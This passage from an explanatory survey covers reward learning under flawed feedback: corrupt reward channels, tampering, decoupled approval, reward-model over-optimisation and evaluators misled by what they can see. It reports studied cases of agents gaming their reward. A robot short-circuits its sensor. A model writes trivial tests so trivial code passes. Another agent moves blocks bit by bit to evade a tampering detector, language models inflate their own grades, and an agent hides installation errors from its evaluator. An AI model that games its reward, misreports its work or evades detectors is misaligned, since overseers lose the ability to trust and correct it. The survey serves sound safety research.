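Chen and colleagues close part of the gap with a protocol that needs only one AI. They assume that the procedure is "ε-robust", meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the nursery asks whether children would like most of the 500 recipes, and the AI says they would like 350. That verdict holds even if up to 99 of the answers are false. The AI first commits to all its answers with a cryptographic code, so it can't change them later, and proves that they lead to the stated verdict. A person then checks a few of them at random. If 100 or more are false, the probability that 20 random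 checks all miss them is at most 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%.

In general, the number of checks is proportional to 1/ε, however long the procedure is. The same margin can also allow for human error. If the person is wrong about 20 recipes, the verdict can still hold despite 79 false answers by the AI. The protocol assumes that the AI can't break the cryptography, but Chen and colleagues also give a slower protocol that doesn't need this assumption.

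A few arbitrary mistakes are therefore tolerable if the outcome doesn't depend on them. This result doesn't cover the nursery's original question, because one wrong answer about one recipe can change the verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest making procedures more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. These methods help with slips and individual quirks, but less with a misconception that most dietitians share.

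*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also assumes that people make mistakes. A person accepts an AI's claim only after it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is 30% and the checks fail independently, a false claim passes all five of a series of five checks 0.24% of the time. If the same misunderstanding affects every check, the figure could be as high as 30%.

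Most of this theory also assumes that the debaters know what will convince the judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that a winning strategy may exist without training ever finding it. In their model, the debaters start with a set of possible judges and don't know which one they face. In each round they propose an answer, exchange arguments and learn only the judge's verdict on those arguments, never the true answer. For some problems, debaters who try to defeat each other can't learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

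Wrong verdicts make learning much harder. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any constant m above 1, there are problems where the best deterministic learner makes at most m mistakes if every verdict is right, but where every learner makes on the order of mk mistakes if the judge gets k rounds wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each round and k of the answers are wrong, the number of mistakes is at most about k + √(km) + m. With m = 10 and k = 50, ignoring constants, that is 82 mistakes, compared with 500 when learning from debate. With the same m, a judge who is wrong in 1% of rounds could therefore leave the AI wrong in about 10% of them, however long training lasts.

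## What happens if the answers are corrupted or the learner can influence them?

A judge's errors do more damage when the learner can seek them out. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making it show the maximum reward. A robot that maximises the sensor reading will stay in the shower, and better training will only make it do so sooner.

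They model this as a corrupt reward MDP, written ⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C⟩. S, A and T are the states, actions and transition function of an ordinary MDP, and R is a set of possible rewards between 0 and 1. Ṙ(s) is the true reward of state s. The corruption function C turns true rewards into sensor readings, so the observed reward is

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In the kitchen, C_s leaves rewards unchanged, so baking a cake worth 0.8 gives a reading of 0.8. In the shower, C_s turns every reward into 1, so a shower worth 0 gives a reading of 1. The agent sees only the readings, R̂, but its regret depends on the true rewards, Ṙ.

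The model also covers a program that was meant to win boat races but instead circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for a high score while losing every race. It also covers agents that hijack their reward channel. These errors are systematic, so the shower gives a reading of 1 no matter how many times the agent visits it.

### Two worlds with the same readings

If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, the robot can't tell the following two worlds apart:

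| | True reward, world 1 | True reward, world 2 | Reading in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Showering | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In world 1 the shower's sensor is broken. In world 2 it's the kitchen's sensor that is wrong, and the robot really should be in the shower. Everitt and colleagues use pairs like this to prove a "no free lunch" theorem:

1. Take any world and flip it, replacing each true reward Ṙ(s) with 1 − Ṙ(s) and each C_s(x) with C_s(1 − x). The two changes cancel, because C_s(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = C_s(Ṙ(s)). The readings are therefore the same in both worlds.
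2. A policy can respond only to what the agent sees, so the agent acts the same way in both worlds. If it collects a true reward of G over t steps in the first, it collects t − G in the flipped one.
3. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can reach in the first world. The highest total in the flipped world is then t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the first world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the flipped one.
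4. These two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.
5. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the first world. If we start from the world where this is largest, step 4 shows that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the greatest possible.

Over ten steps, a robot that always bakes has no regret in world 1 and a regret of 8 in world 2, where it earns 2 instead of 10. A robot that always showers has a regret of 8 in world 1 and none in world 2. A robot that tosses a coin at the start and sticks with the result has an expected regret of 4 in either world, which is half of 8. Mindermann and Armstrong's result about regret relies on this theorem.

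The theorem allows every kind of corruption, including sensors that always show the opposite of the truth, so in practice a designer has to assume something about how readings relate to true rewards.

### Two broken sensors are enough

Everitt and colleagues next make some assumptions that sound generous. The designers guarantee that the readings are correct in certain safe states, such as those in the robot's laboratory. At most q of the remaining, "risky" states are corrupt. The robot can travel between any two states and stay in any of them. High-reward states are also common. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them, for example, have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

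One agent maximises the observed reward. Another uses the observed rewards to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises the true reward it expects. Everitt and colleagues prove that if two states can be corrupt, both agents can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

For example, ten rooms might have readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with at most two of them wrong. Once the Bayesian agent has visited every room, it settles in the one it expects to be best, say the one with a reading of 1. But the readings would be the same if that room were worth 0.1 and the room with a reading of 0.1 were worth 1. In that case the agent would earn 0.1 a step forever when it could be earning 1. Revisiting the rooms wouldn't help, because each sensor covers only its own room and will give the same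 reading again.

This is a worst case. If the agent's prior makes such a swap very unlikely, it has chosen well by its own beliefs, and a designer who shares those beliefs may be satisfied. But corruption often isn't random, as in the shower example, where the shower attracts the robot precisely because its sensor is wrong there.

### Asking about the shower from the kitchen

Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" when the agent can learn about the reward of one state while in another. For example, someone in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worth nothing. In state s, the agent receives a report R̂_s(s′) about the reward of a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s. Any report may be blank. Reports received in a corrupt state may also be false, whatever state they describe, but non-blank reports received in any other state are true.

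Suppose there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and both report that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. The reports must be true, because if either value were false, both states would be corrupt. With ordinary rewards, each state reports only its own value, so state 1 reports 0 and state 2 reports 1. The true rewards could then be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

In general, the agent can learn the true reward of a state if it gets a report from a safe state or from more than 2q states in all. If q is 3 and seven states report, at least four of them are correct and therefore agree, so they outvote the others. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every state meets this condition, the agent learns all the rewards in a finite time and the Bayesian agent's average regret falls to zero. Their bound on that time is

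4 × D × |A|^(2D) × |S|³ steps,

where D is the longest expected journey between two states by the quickest route. For 100 states, four actions and D = 5, this comes to about 21 trillion steps, mainly because the agent in the proof explores by wandering at random.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only from that state, so the condition fails if any state can be corrupt. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning can meet it, because the supervisor can evaluate any situation while the agent is in the laboratory. Learning from stories can also meet it, because stories describe all sorts of situations and the agent can hear them almost anywhere. Watching a person act is a borderline case, because their actions mostly give information about states near the current one.

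All this suits a broken sensor that garbles every answer the robot receives in one place. It's less suited to a supervisor who makes the same honest mistake wherever the robot asks, because all seven witnesses could then give the same wrong answer.

Another assumption limits how many readings are corrupt, rather than where they come from. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) points out that if most readings for each state and action are true and have no noise, the median of all the readings for that state and action is exactly right. Given readings of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 1 and 1, the agent would correctly conclude that the reward is 0.3. In the shower, every reading is wrong, so the median is wrong too.

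With noisy readings, some error is unavoidable even if only a small fraction ε of them are corrupt. The proof again uses two worlds with indistinguishable readings. The best policies in these worlds differ in long-run value by an amount proportional to σ√ε/(1 − γ), where σ measures the noise. If σ = 0.5, ε = 1% and γ = 0.9, the expression equals 0.5. Reducing ε to a quarter only halves the expression.

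### Picking at random from the good options

An agent that can't get reports from elsewhere can still avoid seeking the highest reading. Everitt and colleagues study an agent based on Jessica Taylor's idea of "quantilisation". The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with readings of at least δ, and stays there.

With one corrupt state in a thousand, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), or about 0.968. Because good states are plentiful by assumption, at least 32 states pass it. The agent therefore has about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one and otherwise earns at least 0.968 a step. Its average regret is at most

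1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))² ≈ 0.06,

while the regret of the two earlier agents can be close to 1. The advantage is much smaller if corruption is common. With two corrupt rooms out of ten, the bound is 0.69.

Other kinds of randomness don't have the same effect. A standard learner that makes a random move one time in ten still spends the rest of its time on the tile with the highest reading. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a 25-tile grid. One corrupt tile had a reading of 1 and a true reward of 0, the goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps.

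| Agent | One goal tile | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard method | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning with softer random choices | 0.035 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.765 |

The formula gives δ = 0.8 for this grid, but that threshold helped little when there was only one goal tile. The theorem requires plentiful good states, and most of the tiles were worth only 0.1. The results also varied a lot between runs because the agent commits to whichever tile it picks.

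Quantilisation should work better for the racing boat. Circling the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent that accepted the lower score could choose from many winning policies.

### A button that raises every score

The corruption discussed so far is fixed for each place. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that can tamper with the feedback itself. The paper replaces rewards with approval, a person's score for how good an action would be overall, including its later consequences. The agent takes the action with the highest expected approval and doesn't add up later scores.

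At each step the agent takes an action a and asks about an action k. The person's true approval of k in state s is δ(s, k) (here δ is a score, not a threshold). The agent receives

δ(s, k) + c_s′,

where s′ is the state that follows action a and c_s′ is the corruption in that state. In ordinary approval learning, the agent always asks about the action it's taking, so k = a. In decoupled approval, it draws k and a independently from the same policy and uses the score only to update its opinion of k.

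Suppose useful work has an approval of 1 and pressing a button has an approval of 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. An agent that asks about what it's doing gets 1 for working and 0 + 10 = 10 for pressing, so it learns to press.

With independent queries, an agent that presses the button with probability p gets an average score of 1 + 10p when it asks about work and 10p when it asks about the button:

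| How often it presses | Average score for work | Average score for the button |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Half the time | 6 | 5 |
| 90% of the time | 10 | 9 |

Working scores 1 more than pressing the button, however often the agent presses it. Pressing inflates both actions' scores equally, so the agent gains nothing by it. Uesato and colleagues compare this to a robot that sends each proposed action to a supervisor and acts only after getting a score. The action can't affect its own score because the robot hasn't taken it yet. Decoupling has a similar effect without requiring the supervisor to answer in real time.

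The proof is for policy-gradient methods, which change the probability of an action in proportion to its score. The update for query k is the score multiplied by ∇ log π(k | s), the direction that makes k more likely. Since the probabilities of all queries sum to 1, this direction averages to zero over queries drawn from the policy. The corruption doesn't depend on k, so it is multiplied by this zero average, and the expected update is the same as it would be without the button.

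Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score, needs an extra correction because the agent's policy changes during training, and the agent asks about the button most often when it's also pressing it most often. For example, suppose the agent presses and asks about the button 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% of the time in the second. The button's scores average 9 in the first half and 1 in the second, but nine-tenths of them come from the first half, so the overall average is 8.2. Most of the scores for work come from the second half, and they average only 2.8 overall. If the agent weights each answer by the inverse of the probability of asking that question, both halves count equally. The averages become 5 for the button and 6 for work, which restores work's lead of 1.

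Uesato and colleagues ran this two-action problem 100 times from random starting estimates. With the correction, the agent favoured work on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs. Without it, this happened in only 15 runs, and with ordinary approval in none.

### Moving the blocks

The same group tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D world where feedback passes through physical objects. The distance between two blocks encodes each score, so the agent can change its score by pushing a block. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and then opens a door to reach a large apple worth 10. An episode counts as tampering if the score the agent receives ever differs from the true score by more than 10.

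| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards that it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

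The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a fair estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

Ordinary approval already prevented much of the tampering, because an agent that ignores later scores has no reason to detour to a block. The agent tampered only when its route to the apples passed one.

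The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the tampering detector. Uesato and colleagues trained the detector on examples of tampering, and it caught a separate standard agent in 98% of episodes. But the agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results average only two training runs per method, though the differences are large. The approval also came from a program trained on the true rewards, so the experiment assumes accurate judgements. A human supervisor would have to predict the long-term effects of actions that the agent asks about but may never take.

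The proofs also require corruption that doesn't depend on the query. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions may be "self-aggrandizing", raising the scores for queries about those same actions. A personal assistant might do this by persuading its user that assistants should be persuasive. If the button adds 10 only to scores for pressing the button, work always scores 1 and the button averages 10p, where p is the fraction of the time the agent presses it. Work scores higher while the agent presses less than 10% of the time. Above that, the button scores higher and training makes pressing more frequent. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a guarantee may still be possible if the agent starts out unlikely to take such actions.

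### Approval and self-grading in language models

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train language models using an overseer's approval. Each step receives its immediate reward plus the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, and training ignores the rewards of later steps. They prove that this removes the incentive to take a step now in order to corrupt a later reward. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the approval of the current step if a single action can raise its own score.

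In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that trivial code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on better tests. Training with MONA produced a lower measured reward but much better code.

The overseer must judge each step before seeing how it turns out. When approval depended on outcomes, the agent could again learn to set up a high score in advance. But judging steps before their outcomes are known also prevents the agent from learning a good plan whose early steps look useless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

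A language model that grades its own work can give itself the maximum reward at every step. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves that if an action always gives the maximum observed reward of 1 and honest work gives at most r < 1, the action is better than honest work by at least 1 − r in every state, however patient the agent is.

In one experiment, two small language models were trained to do a task and then grade themselves. When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for summarising news rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured by overlap with reference summaries, stayed around 0.05. A model trained on an external score reached an accuracy of about 0.20. In a third version, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from the external score. Its grades for summaries exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared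 with 0.92 when the grades were the reward. More than half of the exaggeration therefore looks like ordinary overconfidence, which the models showed even when higher grades did not increase their reward.

The third version avoids the incentive only because a trustworthy external score is available. Decoupled approval doesn't need one, as the button example shows, because every score there passes through the corrupted channel.

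### Choosing whom to ask

An agent may also influence which goal it learns. Suppose the meal-planning assistant adopts whichever goal the user names, and she says "comfort food" on Friday nights and "healthy food" on Monday mornings. If comfort food is easier to get right, the assistant can score higher by waiting until Friday to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses learners that pursue a reward function while they're still learning it.

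Their main example is a child who will adopt whatever career either parent recommends. The goal of becoming a banker is worth 10 because it's easy to achieve, and the goal of becoming a doctor is worth 1. A learning process is "riggable" if the learner's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with. It is "uninfluenceable" if facts about the world determine the reward function and the answers are only evidence about those facts. The same rule, "do what the first parent you ask tells you", can be either:

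| What the parents would say | The learning process |
|---|---|
| They agree, and both careers are equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | Riggable |

In the middle row, each parent has a 50% chance of answering "banker", so the child's choice of which parent to ask doesn't change the expected goal. But if the parents would give different answers, that choice still determines the child's career, and no fact about the world makes either answer correct.

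An unriggable learning process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss, with the goal that its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals assigned to white and black. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the program's goal is for its opponent to win, which it can easily achieve by playing badly.

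With a riggable process, the learner can even choose an action that earns less reward under every goal it might adopt, because that action leads it to adopt an easier goal. Suppose that the mother says banker, the father says doctor, and asking the mother loses 1 point under either goal. A future banker gets 10 points by asking the father and 9 by asking the mother, while a future doctor gets 1 by asking the father and 0 by asking the mother. Asking the father scores higher under either goal. Yet the child asks the mother, because her answer makes the child a banker with 9 points, while the father's would make the child a doctor with 1.

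Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes such a certain sacrifice. For any riggable process, one can replace the candidate reward functions, while preserving how they mix, so that the best policy does make one. A riggable learner therefore doesn't necessarily sacrifice reward like this, but it has the same structure as one that does.

They also trained simple agents in a small grid where money lies just to the north, a stethoscope lies just to the south, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The correct goal was whatever the mother would say. When she was certain to say "banker", the riggable agent still went to ask her first and earned 9.5, although going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. It asked because only an answer it had heard could settle its goal, even though it could predict what she would say.

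When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent chose not to ask. Without an answer, it gave each goal a weight of one half, so it took the money and gave itself a reward of 4.9. Its reward under the correct goal was −0.1, whereas fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

### Goals fixed in advance

Armstrong and colleagues remove these incentives by defining the goal counterfactually. An agent told to maximise "the reward that will be written in this envelope in an hour" can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if it is instead told to maximise the reward that would have been written had nobody switched it on. More generally, the designer picks a default policy, and the agent pursues the goal it would have learned by following that policy. In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, and the counterfactual agent avoided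 both mistakes. When a person changes over time, the choice of default also helps determine which version of that person counts.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares this with other designs. In its example, the user wants diamonds, but the agent's program mistakenly rewards rocks. Meeting the user corrects the program, and the agent can also rewrite it by standing on certain tiles.

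| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By whatever the program will reward later | Rewrites the program to reward both, then collects both |
| By what the program rewards now, foreseeing changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By what the program rewards now, ignoring possible changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| By a fixed true reward, with the correction as evidence | Goes to the user as soon as possible and collects diamonds |

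The discussion of *Why we want unbiased learning processes* suggests something close to the third design, in which the agent acts on its current estimate of the reward and updates that estimate only after seeing the result.

The fourth design comes closest to what an oracle model assumes. An agent that knows it forced an answer treats that answer as poor evidence, so it has no reason to force one. But it never observes the true reward, so, like Dewey's value learner, it relies on the designer to specify what counts as evidence. If the designer has told the assistant that people always rate honestly, and the assistant withholds dessert until the user rates dinner 10, it will conclude that she loves having her dessert withheld. Even an agent with a correct model of her answers has an incentive to seek more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate her.

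The counterfactual design doesn't need that model, but it can miss a genuine correction. If the assistant serves a satay and the user discovers she's allergic to peanuts, she will tell it to stop using them. Under a default policy of serving nothing, she would never have found out or given that instruction, so the assistant may ignore it. Letting her change the goal directly would solve this, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

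## How do real evaluators differ from the oracle?

An honest evaluator that the learner can't influence can still give wrong answers. People misjudge what they see, miss what happens out of sight and sometimes can't tell two options apart. Many experiments avoid these problems by using a simulated oracle, a program that answers from a task's known reward. Replacing the program with people shows how much this idealisation affects the results.

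### Simulated judges and human ones

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* compared real evaluators with the oracle in 2017, on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a short description of each task, then watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better clip in each pair. They gave 700 answers per robot task and 5,500 per game.

On the robot tasks, a human answer was typically 50 to 100% as useful as a simulated one. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers worked significantly better than simulated ones. The researchers had asked the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved a useful hint.

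On most of the Atari games, training on people's answers worked as well as training on the program's or slightly worse, and 5,500 human answers often achieved about as much as 3,300 simulated ones. Some contractors probably made mistakes or disagreed with each other. They also worked at an uneven pace, so their labels were concentrated in a few stages of training. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human answers did better than a standard agent trained on the game's own score. An agent that drives at random seldom passes another car, so it learns little from the score at first, whereas the contractors tended to reward any progress toward passing.

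In Ant and Enduro, human feedback helped because people did not simply report the task's reward. Human feedback can therefore achieve more than feedback from the simulated oracle.

The standard robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, which human judges cannot see in a video. The researchers removed this penalty from the reward, which made the comparison easier for the human judges.

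Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, a judge comparing two clips whose rewards differ by 10 points picks the worse one about once in 22,000 tries. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" modifies this model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which raises the error rate to about once in 20.

### Gold rewards

Conversation has no built-in score, so experiments with language models often treat a large reward model's scores as the true reward, called the "gold" reward. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from a limited number of the large model's comparisons, and a policy then learns to maximise the proxy's scores. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that gold reward at first rises roughly as the square root of the policy's distance from the base model, then levels off or falls.

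They measured the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, K. A policy that picks at random from the best 1% of the base model's responses, for example, has K = ln 100, or about 4.6. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the useful distance depends on M, the number of comparisons. If gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the policy's average gain is at most

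σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the probability that any given response is relevant to a new prompt.

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The learner has no information about any other response, so it can't do better than pick the best of these, and the best of m draws from a bell curve improves only as √(2 ln m). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the ceiling is 4.2σ, and the policy gains nothing by moving beyond K = 8.7. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling only to 5.2σ, and doubling it from 4.2σ would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons.

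In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. It also held when the gold model's answers were noisy, but the noise was random, so the result doesn't cover a judge who consistently favours the wrong thing.

The ceiling explains why gold reward stops rising, but not why it can fall. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows how the proxy's errors come to matter more. Training usually includes a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the base model. The best policy under that penalty reweights the base model's responses in proportion to exp(proxy reward/λ). If the proxy overrates a response by N points, the error alone multiplies the response's weight by exp(N/λ).

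Suppose half the base model's responses are good, with a reward of 1, and half are bad, with a reward of 0. The proxy scores them all correctly except for one bad response in a thousand, which it scores 2.

| Penalty λ | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 |

The overrated responses are still rare enough at λ = 0.25 to do little harm, but at λ = 0.1 they make up almost 98% of the policy's output.

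Monteiro Paes and colleagues also write that their exact formula for the gain disproves the square-root law, but the formula and the law agree if rewards follow a bell curve, as Aouad and colleagues assume. In that case, a penalty of λ raises the average reward by σ²/λ and moves the policy a distance of K = σ²/(2λ²), so the gain is exactly σ√(2K). For other distributions, the square root may only be an upper bound.

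One remedy is to average the scores of n reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the result approaches the gold optimum at a rate of 1/√n if the models' errors cancel out on average. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the models share. Retraining the reward model on new human answers also slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

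No single distance from the base model seems safe for all models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training without the usual penalty for moving away from the base model. A 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at values of K that caused no immediate collapse in either a smaller or a larger model.

The gold model only approximates human judgement. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), the "golden" model matched people's choices in 75.2% of validation comparisons. Some mismatches may come from people disagreeing with each other. But if the gold model shares a mistake with the proxy, a policy can exploit that mistake and the gold reward will keep rising.

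### Judging from what is visible

Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, uses an example to explain how sincere feedback can reward the wrong behaviour. A user asks an AI system to book a table at a restaurant that is full. The system hacks into the bookings and replaces another customer's name with the user's. She sees that she has a table and gives a thumbs up.

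Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formula for what such feedback teaches. Let s be everything that happened, o(s) the part the evaluator sees, and G(s) the true return. B(s′ | o) is the probability she assigns to s′ after seeing o. She then judges s by

G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′).

If what she sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness, unlimited comparisons teach a standard learner G_obs instead of G.

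In one example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can hide error messages, so an empty log may mean that it hid a failure or never tried. Suppose a working installation is worth 6, doing nothing 0, a failure with a visible error −5 and a failure with a hidden error −6. Half of all attempts fail. If the evaluator thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of concealing a failure, she rates that log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

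| What the agent does | True average | Average as she judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs, showing errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs, hiding errors | 0 | 2.4 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −1.2 |

Hiding errors scores best unless she thinks an empty log is at least 83% likely to conceal a failure.

Too much suspicion also causes problems. Lang and colleagues describe a PhD student who could report the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of an hour-long meeting on next steps. A student who fears that the supervisor will underrate the work may spend the whole hour reporting it. They call this "overjustification", and use "deceptive inflation" for misleading the evaluator to look better.

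They prove that if a policy trained on appearances looks better than a truly optimal policy but is actually worse, people must overestimate its return more than the optimal policy's, underestimate it less, or both. This is because apparent return minus true return equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate for any policy, and this difference is larger for the policy trained on appearances.

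A designer could respond by modelling what the evaluator believes. If the evaluator likes an empty log because she thinks nothing happened, the learner can treat her rating as approval of doing nothing. Lang and colleagues tested this method in four small simulations where ordinary training failed, and it found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback did not fully determine the true return.

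That ambiguity can remain even if the designer knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. If she thinks the two cases equally likely and rates a success at 5, any two rewards that average 5 fit her rating. They could be 6 if the agent would have shown an error and 4 if it would have hidden one, or 0 and 10. The second pair would teach the agent to hide errors. Without this ambiguity, a small mistake in the model of the evaluator's beliefs provably causes only a small mistake in the inferred return.

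People don't really assign probabilities to complete sequences of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features. It discusses an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the designer knows that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, their approval is good evidence that grasping is valuable.

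In this model, the evaluator's rating is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present. If she always believes either that the hand both grasped and lifted the ball or that it did neither, we can infer only the combined value of grasping and lifting from her ratings. A clip in which she believes the hand grasped the ball without lifting it would let us infer each value separately.

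The designer doesn't need the evaluator's exact list of features, as long as the chosen model can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI system, but their paper is theoretical and leaves testing this to later work. The approach is meant to cover evaluators who see everything and still misunderstand it, such as someone who can't tell whether a long mathematical proof is correct.

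### Ratings that mix means with ends

Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may prefer the taste, or may dislike it and care about their health. An assistant should cook more vegetables for the first person and look for healthier ice cream for the second. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study learners that confuse the two. They define a mixed reward, up to a change of scale or a constant, as

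r̂ = (1 − β) r + βV\*.

Here r is the true reward of being in a state, V\* measures how good the future looks from that state under the best policy, and β is the share of V\* in the mixture.

One example has three states, which could stand for a family's ordinary days, packing and holidays. Suppose an ordinary day is worth 0, a day of packing −1 and a one-day holiday 100. If the family wants to go away, each ordinary day has a 1% chance of leading to a day of packing. After a day of packing, they can go on holiday or keep packing. After a holiday, they return to ordinary days.

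| | True reward | Value of the future, relative to an ordinary day | Mixture with β = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Packing | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Holiday | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The best plan averages 102 days per holiday and earns 99 points in that time, or 0.97 a day. Under the mixed reward, the same plan earns about 1.0 a day, while packing forever earns 1.9. An assistant that maximises the mixed reward therefore keeps the family packing, at a true reward of −1 a day, the worst possible result. With these numbers, a mixture of just over 2% is enough to cause this.

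Ordinary comparisons can produce a much stronger mixture. Suppose a person compares single steps from the same starting point and judges each by where it leads. The starting point's reward cancels out, leaving only the difference in future value. If the learner assumes that people judge only the rewards within the steps, it will attribute this difference to reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with enough such comparisons, the learned reward is V\* itself, so β is 1.

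The contractors who rewarded progress in Enduro were also treating a means as an end, and the agent learned faster as a result. But Marklund and colleagues expect severe harm when the agent can't often return to the most rewarding states and can easily stay in a state that can lead to high reward but is unpleasant in itself. Their theorems about severe failure cover only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of mixing means with ends to be too strict for most real settings.

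### Questions that are hard to answer

A robot that doesn't know how fast its user wants it to move might consider every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Asking whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would split the range in half. A perfect oracle could answer, but she probably can't tell the difference. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Asking Easy Questions* to criticise a popular method that picks questions by how many hypotheses the answer should rule out. They prove that a question with identical options counts as optimal under that method, even though the answer reveals nothing.

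They instead choose the question Q with the largest expected information gain:

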